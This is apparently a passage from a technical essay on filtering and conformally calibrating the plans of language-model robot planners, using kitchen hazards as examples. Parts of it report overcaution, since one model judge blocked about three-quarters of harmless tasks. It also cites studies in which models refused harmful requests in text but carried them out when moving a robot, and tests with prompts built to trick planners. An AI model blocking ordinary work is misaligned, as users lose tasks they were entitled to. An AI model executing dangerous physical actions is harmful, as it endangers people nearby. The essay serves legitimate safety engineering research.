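
| What is left | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the check removed every plan that fits the instruction | refuses, names the hazard and suggests a safe alternative if there is one |
| Only "an option not listed here", or no option that passes the threshold | asks what the user wants |
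| One plan | carries it out |
| Several plans | asks which one |

The first two rows separate a dangerous request from a missing option, which KnowNo's catch-all lumps together.

### Why the check comes first

In the earlier example of a confident mistake, the metal bowl scored 0.85, the plastic bowl 0.08 and the other three options a combined 0.07. Only the metal bowl passed the cut-off of 0.20, so the robot microwaved it. If a check removes the metal bowl first and the software rescales the other scores to add up to 1, the plastic bowl gets 0.08/0.15, or 0.53. The other three options total 0.47, and if they split it equally, none of them passes. The robot then heats the plastic bowl.

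If the check ran after the threshold instead, it would leave an empty set even though there was a safe bowl on the counter. If it ran only after the person answered the robot's question, the robot might offer the metal bowl and then refuse to use it. Either order would still prevent the fire if the check works. Checking first also keeps the metal bowl off the list of options the robot offers, so a hurried helper can't choose it by mistake.

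A robot that checks options for safety before showing them to the user needs to check again just before it acts. A user who picks "an option not listed here" can name any action, including a dangerous one, and the scene can change before the robot moves.

A faulty check can also make the robot act when it would otherwise have asked the user. Suppose the set contains a microwave-safe plastic bowl and a ceramic bowl with a metal rim before the check. If the check wrongly removes the plastic bowl and fails to detect the metal rim, only the ceramic bowl is left, so the robot heats it without asking. Telling the user which options the check removed, and why, would give them a chance to object.

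### Written rules

The simplest check is a list of rules, such as "never run the microwave with metal inside". *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) presents a more flexible version called RoboGuard. A designer writes general rules in ordinary language, such as that the robot must not physically harm anyone. A language model that never sees the user's instruction then applies the rules to a map of the robot's surroundings and writes constraints in temporal logic. Conventional software checks the proposed plan against these constraints. If the plan breaks one, the software replaces it with a plan that satisfies them all.

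Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. But a language model writes those constraints, and it can leave one out. In some of their tests, for instance, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

RoboGuard was tested on a wheeled robot, in simulation and in real buildings, with GPT-4o as the planner. Most of the simulated tests used prompts designed to trick the planner. With the strongest prompts prepared in advance, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%. It allowed every harmless task, but those tasks consisted of finding objects and inspecting areas. A kitchen, where the same tray is safe on the counter and unsafe in the oven, would be a harder test of whether the rules block too much.

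### A model that judges danger

A designer can instead use a second model to check whether each action is dangerous. *RoboSafe* (2025) compares several checks on SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks, using three robot planners built on GPT-4o. AgentSpec applies rules that people wrote in advance. ThinkSafe uses a model to judge every action. RoboSafe, the paper's own system, combines the two approaches. A model that handles images and text lists the visible objects and their properties, retrieves three similar cases from a memory, and writes small logical tests for the action, such as whether the robot is holding a knife. Ordinary code runs the tests and blocks the action if any test detects a danger.

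These are averages over the three planners:

| Check | Unsafe tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe (model as judge) | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe (model writes tests for the scene) | 4.8% | 89.0% |

The fixed rules missed most hazards. The model judge caught most of them but also stopped about three-quarters of the harmless tasks. RoboSafe did well both at catching hazards and at allowing harmless tasks, although its developers ran the comparison and gave its memory eight examples generated from the benchmark's training tasks.

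*RoboSafe* illustrates why context matters with the instruction "turn on the microwave", which is harmless if there is only food inside and dangerous if there is a fork. The corresponding task in its published examples is easier because the instruction tells the robot to put the fork in and turn the microwave on. *SayDo*, whose own instructions do not name the hazard, classes SafeAgentBench among the benchmarks that put it in the instruction. RoboSafe's 4.8% may therefore be too optimistic for a kitchen where the instruction doesn't mention the fork.

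Whether an option is safe can depend on what the robot does later. Turning on a stove, for example, is safe if the robot later turns it off. RoboSafe keeps track of these required follow-up steps and can insert one that is missing. On long tasks with hazards of this kind, the planners produced a safe plan 10% of the time without a check and 37% of the time with RoboSafe. With ThinkSafe they did so 6% of the time, apparently because it often blocked harmless steps.

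### A feasibility score

Ren and colleagues assume that the robot can carry out whatever KnowNo proposes. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, drop this assumption and multiply each option's score by an estimate of whether the action is feasible:

new score = model's score for the option × feasibility.

Their best version estimates feasibility with two tests. The first gives 1 if every object in the plan is in the scene and 0 if not, which removes plans involving objects the model made up. The second gives the probability that a language model assigns to "True" when asked whether the action is "possible and safe".

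As an invented example, suppose the metal bowl scores 0.33 and the plastic one 0.46, with feasibility estimates of 0.05 and 0.95. Multiplying each score by its estimate gives about 0.02 and 0.44, so a cut-off of 0.20 leaves only the plastic bowl.

Mullen and Manocha tested this on KnowNo's kitchen tasks, using GPT-4 and a small wheeled robot. The robot drove to the chosen object, and a person put it in the robot's basket. At a planning success rate of 70%, the robot asked for help in 42% of cases, compared with 63% for KnowNo.

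The evidence on safety is thinner. They report only a qualitative improvement on tasks with a safety component, and the prompt for the second test includes the metal bowl in the microwave as a worked example, with the answer "False". They also tried a range of thresholds instead of calibrating one, so the 70% is a measured result without a guarantee. Ivanova and colleagues later combined the score with conformal calibration in their own kitchen test, but the prediction sets were still nearly the same size whether the ambiguity concerned the user's taste, where the robot needs to ask, or safety, where it often doesn't.

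Multiplying the scores also lets a strong preference outweigh a danger. If the metal bowl scores 0.85 for preference and 0.30 for feasibility, and the plastic bowl scores 0.08 and 0.95, the products are 0.26 and 0.08. Only the metal bowl passes the cut-off, although its feasibility score indicates that it is probably unsafe. A separate minimum for feasibility, such as 0.50, would prevent this.

The question to the model must mention safety explicitly, because a robot can easily carry out many dangerous plans. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 23 models on 12,279 tasks. The best planner failed to produce a valid plan on 0.4% of the tasks but produced dangerous plans on 28.3%.

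### Coverage after filtering

Any of these checks can break the conformal guarantee by removing the labelled plan. Let r be the share of scenes in which this happens. If the engineer computes the threshold first and adds the check later, then

P(labelled plan is in the final set) ≥ 1 − ε − r.

With ε = 15% and r = 4%, the guarantee falls from 85% to 81%.

To restore the coverage guarantee, the engineer also runs the check on the calibration scenes and computes the threshold from the options that remain. If the check removed a scene's labelled plan, no threshold can include it, so the software sets that scene's score, κ, to infinity. In a simplified example with 400 calibration scenes, the check removes 16 labelled plans that would all otherwise have passed the threshold, and the other scores stay the same.

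| Procedure | Cut-off, as a rank among the original values of κ | Labelled plans kept |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 341st | 341 of 400 |
| Check added after calibration | 341st | 325 of 400 |
| Check included in calibration | 357th | 341 of 400 |

In the last row, the 16 infinite values go to the end of the list, so the 341st smallest value is the one that used to be 357th. The usual rank argument applies again and gives at least 85% coverage. To reach that coverage, the robot has to accept lower-scoring options, so it may ask more questions, but every option it offers has passed the check.

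This works only if the check removes few of the labelled plans. If it removes 60 of the 400, the 341st value is infinite, and no threshold can achieve 85%. A check that blocked three-quarters of harmless tasks, as ThinkSafe did, would leave far too few plans to reach 85%.

The check must also work the same way in use as it did during calibration. RoboSafe adds new cases to its memory as it operates, so it may remove a plan today that it allowed last month. To keep the guarantee, an engineer has to freeze the memory or recalibrate after each update.

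If the user asks the robot to put the metal bowl in the microwave and the annotator labels that plan as correct, the robot is right to remove it, but the removal counts as a miss. Annotators should label such scenes "refuse", so that coverage measures whether the robot's options include the right response.

None of this limits how often the safety check misses a hazard. Limiting that rate requires calibrating the check separately, as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) does for its warning system.

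### A knife for a cook or a child

Handing a knife to a cook is ordinary, but handing one to a small child is dangerous. The plan "hand the knife to the person" describes both cases, so a check based only on the plan has to allow both or block both.

*HazardArena* (2026) tests robots on matched pairs of this kind. In the "baby" group, both instructions ask for the same sort of hand-over, but only one is safe. The real-robot tests used an arm controlled by π0, a model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. After training on safe examples alone, the arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones, averaged over five groups. After training that included refusals, it completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the unsafe ones.

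*HazardArena* warns that a robot may fail at a dangerous task only because it drops something. Clumsiness does not explain this result, because the arm completed the safe tasks as often as before. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat similar instructions differently, but it does not test a separate filter, because the refusals come from the arm's own controller.

Defenders of filtering can reply that a good check examines the scene as well as the plan. RoboGuard, for example, updates its constraints as its map changes. In one test, the robot was told to find and collide with a person. RoboGuard let the robot explore while the map was empty. Once the robot had detected someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept it away from them.

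The reply depends on the robot seeing correctly. Ravichandran and colleagues list an accurate map among RoboGuard's requirements, and the check would fail if the robot mistook a child for a short adult. When the robot can't tell who is there, it could ask "Who is the knife for?" or leave the knife on a high counter. The question is about the scene, so the person may well be able to answer it even if they know nothing about the hazard.

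### A clear order that is unsafe

When a user says "put the metal bowl in the microwave" and means it, the robot should refuse. Modern language models often refuse dangerous requests in conversation, so they might also refuse this one without a separate check.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested seven frontier models on a set of harmful robot instructions called RoboHarm. The models refused 73% of the requests as text but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of the requests in its trials on a real robot. The models sometimes missed the hazard and sometimes recognised it but went ahead anyway. Many of the refusals depended on uncertainty about what an object was rather than on the harm.

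The problem seems to persist in newer models. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six models, including Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5, on four of the RoboHarm instructions, with 20 trials per model on each instruction. On three of the four instructions, no model refused more than once in 20 trials.

These results are a reason to have a model check safety in text, as a separate step, before any model moves the arm. But even in text, the models accepted 27% of the harmful requests.

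Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, makes refusal one of three possible decisions, alongside carrying out the instruction and asking. The system judges the instruction as a whole before the robot acts. It samples ten answers from a language model about whether the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and combines them with the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk to estimate the probability of each condition. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost from this table:

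| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe, the expected loss is 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 for carrying it out, 4 × 0.90 = 3.6 for refusing and 1 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.10 = 1.1 for asking, so the robot asks. If clear and unsafe are the only two possibilities, it asks whenever the chance that the instruction is unsafe is between about 5% and 60%.

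Asking the user a question does little good if the user insists on the instruction, because the robot must still choose between carrying it out and refusing. If the robot still estimates a 10% chance that the action is unsafe, it goes ahead because acting has the lower expected penalty. It would refuse if the penalty for an unsafe action were 100 instead of 20. Whoever sets these penalties therefore decides how much risk the robot will accept when a user insists, and should probably set them with such users in mind.

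Derner fitted the system on 432 household instructions and tested it on text descriptions with three small language models. It carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.6%. Derner chose the set of candidate designs after seeing test results, so a test on new instructions would be more convincing.

"Place the bowl in the microwave" has a safe reading and a dangerous one. A system that judges the instruction as a whole can only act, ask or refuse. Checking each option suits ambiguous requests better because it lets the system remove the dangerous reading before asking the user.

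### When the check blocks harmless tasks

A robot that refuses everything never starts a fire. The figures from *RoboSafe* allow a rough estimate of what each check costs the user. Take 1,000 instructions, of which 50 are dangerous, and assume that the benchmark's rates apply:

| Check | Dangerous tasks prevented | Harmless tasks lost | Lost per danger prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 9 | 48 | 5.3 |
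| ThinkSafe | 38 | 685 | 17.9 |
| RoboSafe | 40 | 69 | 1.7 |

The case for ThinkSafe is reasonable if only the harms are compared, because a kitchen fire is far worse than 18 bowls of cold soup. But under Derner's weighting, an unsafe action is only five times as bad as a wrong refusal, and ThinkSafe would be worse than no check. Neither comparison accounts for the owner, who will probably switch the check off, and lose its protection, if the robot fails at three out of four ordinary requests.

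Excessive caution can be hard to predict. Derner also tried a simpler system that relied only on the ten sampled answers. With two of the six model set-ups, it never carried out a clear instruction, even when all ten answers said "clear". Calibration had assigned a small probability to "unsafe", and at a penalty of 20 that was enough to make the robot ask every time. Adding the model's ratings solved the problem.

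A strict check can also cover only the requests where a mistake could cause serious harm. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 instructions involve heat or blades, and all 50 dangerous ones are among them. Running ThinkSafe on just those 100 would still prevent about 38 dangerous tasks but lose only about 36 harmless ones. The benefit depends on sorting the requests correctly, because a hazard outside the group, such as pouring bleach into an acid, would go unchecked.

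## Calibrating the chance of an unsafe option directly

A safety check that removes dangerous plans will sometimes miss one, and most of the checks described so far come with no limit on how often. The rank argument behind conformal prediction can provide a limit if the engineer applies it to the unsafe options instead of the correct plan. The goal becomes

P(the set contains no unsafe option) ≥ 1 − α,

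where α is the share of cases in which an unsafe option may slip through. The derivation needs only exchangeability and labels that mark every unsafe option in the calibration scenarios.

### A threshold set by the unsafe options

1. For each of N calibration scenarios, the software records M, the highest score the model gave to any unsafe option.
2. It sorts the N values and sets λ to the ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest.
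3. In a new scene, it keeps only the options that score above λ.

An unsafe option gets into the new set exactly when the new scene's M is above λ. If the scenes are exchangeable, the new M is equally likely to have any rank among the N+1 values, so it is at most λ with probability at least 1 − α.

With α = 10% and N = 19, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose each of the 19 scenarios offers at least one unsafe option, and the sorted values of M (invented here) are

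0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.13, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24, 0.29, **0.35**, 0.58.

Since 20 × 0.90 = 18, λ is the 18th smallest calibration value, 0.35. The new M is equally likely to take any of 20 ranks, and in 18 of them it is no higher than λ, so the chance that it is no higher than λ is 90%.

In the first kitchen example, the plastic bowl scored 0.46 and the metal one 0.33. The ordinary cut-off of 0.20 kept both, but with λ = 0.35 only the plastic bowl stays.

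A smaller α raises λ and removes options, whereas a smaller ε adds them. The two methods also behave in opposite ways when there are too few examples. For α = 4%, the formula gives 20 × 0.96 = 19.2, which rounds up to 20, but there are only 19 values. The safe convention is to keep no options, so the robot would have to refuse or ask an open question every time.

The guarantee holds no matter who chooses from the set or how carelessly. A hurried helper can't pick the metal bowl from a set that leaves it out, so the chance that the chosen option is unsafe is at most α. The guarantee does not cover a plan that the helper names instead of choosing from the set. It is also an average over scenes, so the error rate among single-option sets can be higher than α.

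Nineteen scenarios are too few for a real product. If they are independent draws and the scores have no ties, about one in twelve samples of this size gives a threshold that lets an unsafe option through in more than 20% of scenes.

Many real scenes offer no unsafe option, and for these M counts as zero. This can make the guarantee meaningless. By the rough estimate made earlier, about 11% of scenarios in Liang and colleagues' main test offered an unsafe option, so a robot that kept every option in every scene would meet a target of α = 15%.

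The engineer can avoid this by calibrating only on scenes that offer a hazard, which gives

P(no unsafe option in the set, given that the scene offers one) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 10% and hazards in 11% of scenes, at most 1.1% of all sets would contain an unsafe option, compared with the 7.0% that Liang and colleagues measured for KnowNo. The software can apply this threshold to every scene, so it doesn't need to recognise which scenes are hazardous. But the threshold also removes harmless options in ordinary scenes.

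### When one threshold can't serve both goals

To keep its coverage guarantee, the robot needs a cut-off no higher than 1 − q̂. To keep unsafe options out, it must accept only scores above λ. One threshold serves both goals only if

1 − q̂ > λ.

A cut-off of 1 − q̂ then meets both targets, so the chance that the set misses the labelled plan or contains an unsafe option is at most ε + α, which is 25% here.

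In the bowl example, 1 − q̂ is 0.20 and λ is 0.35, so the engineer has to give up some coverage to use λ as the cut-off. If the correct plan scores above 0.35 in only 280 of 400 calibration scenes, coverage falls from 85% to about 70%.

In KnowNo's main test with GPT-4 Turbo, the threshold for 85% coverage let an unsafe option into 7.0% of sets. This suggests that one threshold could roughly meet both the coverage target and a limit of α = 10% on sets with an unsafe option, but not a limit of 5%. In the safety-critical scenarios, 64% of sets contained an unsafe option, so α would have to be about 64% for one threshold to meet both targets.

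Many unsafe options fit the instruction well, so the fix is to get a second score from the model, for example by asking it how likely each plan is to be harmless in this scene. The scores below are invented.

| Option | Score for what the user wants | Score for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.33 | 0.96 |

A threshold of 0.35 on the first score would keep only the metal bowl, so this scene would be one of the 10% in which the guarantee allows a failure. With the second score, the engineer repeats the same steps, recording the highest *safety* score the model gave to any unsafe option in each hazardous scenario. If the resulting threshold is 0.60, it removes the metal bowl and keeps the plastic one.

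The software then uses the first score to apply an ordinary conformal threshold to the remaining options. The engineer should calibrate this second threshold with the safety filter already running, on different scenarios from those used for the first threshold, because the rank argument depends on the filter being fixed in advance.

An unreliable safety score does not break the guarantee, but it makes the robot less useful. If the model often gives melamine plates a safety score of 0.97, λ rises to about that level, and the filter removes the plastic bowl too.

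### Counting a fire as worse than a melted tray

The threshold λ treats all unsafe options alike. Conformal risk control, a generalisation of conformal prediction, lets the engineer give them different weights. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) replaces the yes-or-no measure of whether the set missed with a loss, which can be any number up to a known maximum B.

For a robot, the loss could be the cost of the most harmful option in the set. The software tries each possible cut-off t and chooses the lowest for which

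(total loss in the n calibration scenarios at cut-off t + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss in a new scene is then at most α, which is now an amount of harm. The extra B is the maximum possible loss, which the formula uses for the new scene because its actual loss is still unknown.

If the loss is 1 when the set contains an unsafe option and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the threshold derived above. With 19 scenarios and α = 10%, the total loss may be at most 20 × 0.10 − 1 = 1. At most one scenario's value may therefore exceed the threshold, which is again the 18th smallest value.

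Suppose a melted tray costs $30 and a ruined microwave costs $200. The engineer has 400 calibration scenarios and will accept an expected loss of $1.50 per instruction. The total calibration loss can then be at most 401 × $1.50 − $200 = $401.50, so the cut-off can let through up to two ruined microwaves or thirteen melted trays.

Guarding against rare disasters takes far more data. If the worst outcome is a $20,000 fire, the B term alone is about $50 per instruction with 400 scenarios. To guarantee an expected loss of at most $1, the engineer would need at least 19,999 scenarios, even if none of them produced a loss.

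With ordinary losses, the method is not much more cautious than it needs to be. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate a program that outlines gut polyps, so that it would miss at most 10% of a polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87%. None of their tests involved a robot.

The theorem requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. The loss from the worst option in the set meets this condition, because a higher cut-off can only remove options. But the loss from what the robot does may increase. In the example with the metal bowl at 0.46 and the plastic one at 0.33, the robot asks when the cut-off is 0.20. At 0.40 only the metal bowl is left, so the robot heats it without asking. For losses that can increase in this way, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can come arbitrarily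 close to the maximum, whatever α the user chose.

Their repair is to assign each cut-off the highest loss that it or any stricter cut-off would cause. In this scene, a cut-off of 0.20 would count as though the robot had microwaved the metal bowl. This restores the guarantee, but it makes the robot very cautious if many scenes are like this. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a milder one that adjusts the average loss instead of the loss in each scenario. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof works because the procedure is *stable*, which roughly means that one more calibration example would hardly change how well it does. Stable procedures can therefore have guarantees even when a stricter cut-off sometimes increases the loss. For a kitchen robot, it seems simpler to limit the loss from the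 worst option in the set, which needs no repair.

### Sets of possible facts instead of possible plans

Ordinary coverage can limit harm if the set contains possible states of the world. Suppose a robot has to warm some soup and its camera can't tell whether the rim of the bowl is painted or metal. The designer rates each outcome, with higher numbers for better ones:

| Action | Painted rim | Metal rim |
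|---|---|---|
| Microwave the bowl | 10 | 0 |
| Move the soup to a glass dish, then microwave it | 8 | 8 |
| Leave the soup cold | 3 | 3 |

The robot builds a prediction set of possible rims, then picks the action whose worst result over that set is best. If the set contains only "painted", it microwaves the bowl, and the worst result is 10. If the set contains both rims, the three actions have worst results of 0, 8 and 3, so it moves the soup to the glass dish, which has the 8.

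Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study this rule. Write u(a, y) for the value of action a when the true state is y. If the set contains the true state, the actual result can't be worse than the worst one over the set. It follows that

P(actual value ≥ worst value over the set) ≥ 1 − α.

This works because adding a state to the set makes the robot more careful, whereas adding a plan gives it another action it might take. If the set contains both possible rims, the robot uses the glass dish. With both bowls in the set, it instead asks a question and offers the metal bowl as an option.

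The rule is cautious. If there is a 95% chance that the rim is painted, microwaving the bowl has an average value of 9.5, better than the 8 for the glass dish. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the rule is still the best one against the least favourable distribution of cases, if α is below 50% and the decision maker knows only that the sets have the stated coverage.

Their method, Risk-Averse Calibration, builds more useful sets. A robot doesn't need to tell glass from plain ceramic if both can go in the microwave. The method looks for an action and a value that the action will probably reach, then puts in the set every state in which the action reaches that value. In experiments on medical diagnosis and recommendation systems, they report better results than existing methods while keeping the guarantee.

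The guarantee does not limit how bad the outcome is in the remaining cases. With α = 10%, the set may leave out the true rim type one time in ten, and the robot may then start a fire. The guaranteed value can also be low if no action works well in every state. The table of values also has to be right, because if the designer assigns a value of 10 to microwaving a metal rim, the robot will microwave it.

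The region that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues draw around a pedestrian's predicted path is also a set of possible states. If its radius is 1.2 metres and the car must stay at least 1 metre from the pedestrian, a car that stays at least 2.2 metres from the predicted path is at a safe distance whenever the set contains the pedestrian's real path.

### Guarantees tested on cars and robots

Three systems are all described in terms of safety or soundness, but they guarantee different events. *SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) chooses paths for a self-driving car. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the system stops a robot arm before it spills something. *CompCPZ* (Zhang, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) works out which positions satisfy an instruction.

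| System | Guaranteed event | What else it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Doula and colleagues | The set contains at least one safe path | The driving data contain only safe paths |
| Kim and colleagues | A movement that would cause a spill is rejected | The fallback action is harmless |
| Zhang and colleagues | An inner region contains only acceptable positions, and an outer region contains all of them | The software has understood the instruction |

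#### SafePath: at least one safe path

SafePath works much like KnowNo. One language model proposes several three-second paths, a second scores them as lettered options, and a conformal threshold removes some of them. The first theorem guarantees ordinary coverage, so a set with one safe path and three that hit a cyclist satisfies it.

A second theorem extends the guarantee to the path the car follows. If the set contains only one path, the car takes it. If it contains several paths that are similar enough, the car takes the one with the fewest predicted collisions. Otherwise a person takes over. The proof assumes that similar paths are equally safe and that the person always acts safely. The software measures similarity with a text-comparison model, but the car could clip the cyclist on one path and miss on another with a similar description.

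On nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving, SafePath's paths collided in 0.13% of cases, compared with 0.44% for GPT-Driver, an earlier planner based on a language model. In a traffic simulator, SafePath succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-Driver. In these tests, Doula and colleagues set the similarity requirement low enough that a person never had to take over.

The guarantee does not explain these results. The appendix gives the 0.13% figure for α = 50%, where the theorem requires a safe path in only half of the sets. Measured coverage was also 3 points below the target at α = 10% and 13 points below it at α = 50%. For the coverage test alone, the researchers added the recorded driver's path to the list of candidates. In normal use, the list might contain no safe path, and changing the threshold cannot add one.

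How the car chooses from the set seems to matter more. At α = 30%, it collided in 0.20% of cases when it took the path with the fewest predicted collisions, 0.37% when it chose at random and 0.47% when it took the path that the language model scored highest. According to the main text, conformal prediction reduced collisions from 0.20% to 0.13%, but the appendix lists 0.20% as a result *with* conformal prediction at α = 30%, so the size of its contribution is unclear. The poor result for the highest-scoring path is another reason to score danger separately.

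#### A robot arm that stops before a spill

Kim and colleagues apply the rank argument to the failures, as is done to set the threshold λ. Their robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. A learned model predicts how the scene will change if the arm carries out its next movements, and a classifier estimates the chance of a spill. The arm goes ahead if the estimate is below a cut-off and otherwise holds still.

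To set the cut-off, they recorded 50 trials in which the rice did spill, and noted the highest chance of a spill that the software had predicted just beforehand. With α = 12%, the formula selects the sixth lowest of these 50 predictions. If new spills are exchangeable with the recorded ones, then

P(the arm goes ahead, given that the movement would cause a spill) ≤ α.

Harmless movements can't dilute this guarantee, because it concerns only the movements that would cause a spill.

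One version used a camera, and the other also had a touch sensor on the gripper. Each was tested in 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

| Version | Cut-off for the predicted chance of a spill | Full bottle: rice spilled | Empty bottle: arm allowed to pour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

The 14% spill rate is seven spills in 50 trials, with a 95% interval of 6–27%, so it is consistent with the 12% target. The two versions were equally safe, but the one with a touch sensor was much more useful. Before calibration, the camera-only version had estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. Calibration compensated for these underestimates by stopping the arm even when the estimated chance of a spill was low, which also blocked most of the harmless pours.

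Stopping is also not always safe. In another task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, where holding still would overheat the wax. A controller trained only on camera images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. After the model was trained to predict infrared images as well, the controller lifted the pan every time, even though it had only the ordinary camera during the test. This improvement came from the model and carried no conformal guarantee.

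#### An inner and an outer region

A robot told to put a cup near the red plate or the blue plate may aim for the middle of a region that contains both plates, and leave the cup between them. CompCPZ avoids this by keeping the area near each plate separate. It also draws an inner and an outer version of each area. If conformal calibration gives a margin of 2 centimetres, for example, the inner version is 2 centimetres smaller on every side than the estimated area, and the outer version is 2 centimetres larger.

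With a chosen probability for each clause of the instruction,

inner region ⊆ truly acceptable region ⊆ outer region.

The outer region gives coverage because it leaves out no acceptable position. Everything in the inner region is acceptable, which is the property KnowNo's sets lack. To combine clauses, the software takes the overlap of their regions for "and" and joins the regions for "or". For "not", the new inner region is everything outside the old outer region, and the new outer region is everything outside the old inner one. The clauses' error rates add up, so an instruction with four clauses at 5% each has a guarantee of 80%.

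In simulations with four kinds of artificial sensor noise, coverage stayed within one percentage point of the target. Zhang and colleagues also used the method to direct a four-legged robot around a room, and the robot reached an acceptable place in all 12 trials. When they used a method that drew one box around all the acceptable areas, the robot never reached an acceptable place, and it went onto a forbidden rug in all three trials that included one.

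"Acceptable" here means that a position fits the instruction. If the user says "put the plastic tray near the burner", the inner region will contain positions near the burner. The user or the designer has to write a separate clause for avoiding the burner.

### What someone still has to label

Calibrating the threshold λ requires a judgement on every option, whereas KnowNo requires only one label per scenario, the correct plan. If each judgement takes as long as one of Ren and colleagues' single-step labels, labelling 400 scenarios with five options each takes about seven and a half hours instead of one and a half.

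Missed hazards make the threshold too low. In the example with 19 scenarios, suppose the annotator misses the unsafe options that scored 0.35 and 0.58, and marks nothing else in those two scenes as unsafe. The 18th smallest value drops to 0.24, so the metal bowl, at 0.33, stays in the set. If the annotator would overlook a hazard in a share η of new scenes, the limit on the chance of an unsafe set rises from α to α + η. False alarms can make the threshold too high. If the annotator wrongly marks a safe plan that scored 0.90 as unsafe in one of the low-scoring scenes, λ rises to 0.58 and the plastic bowl drops out of the set.

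The hazardous scenes must also resemble the ones the robot will meet, which is hard to ensure when hazards are rare and an engineer has to invent them. People tend to think of well-known dangers, such as metal in a microwave, which the language model's training data probably covers. The model will give these dangers low safety scores, so λ will be low. An unfamiliar danger, such as a plate with a thin metal rim, may then easily score above λ.

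Recording real failures avoids this bias but is practical only when the failures are minor. Kim and colleagues could spill rice 50 times. A 1% limit would take at least 99 spills, which is tedious but possible. Starting 99 kitchen fires would be too dangerous, so for the worst hazards the labels have to come from simulations or from people's judgement of written plans.
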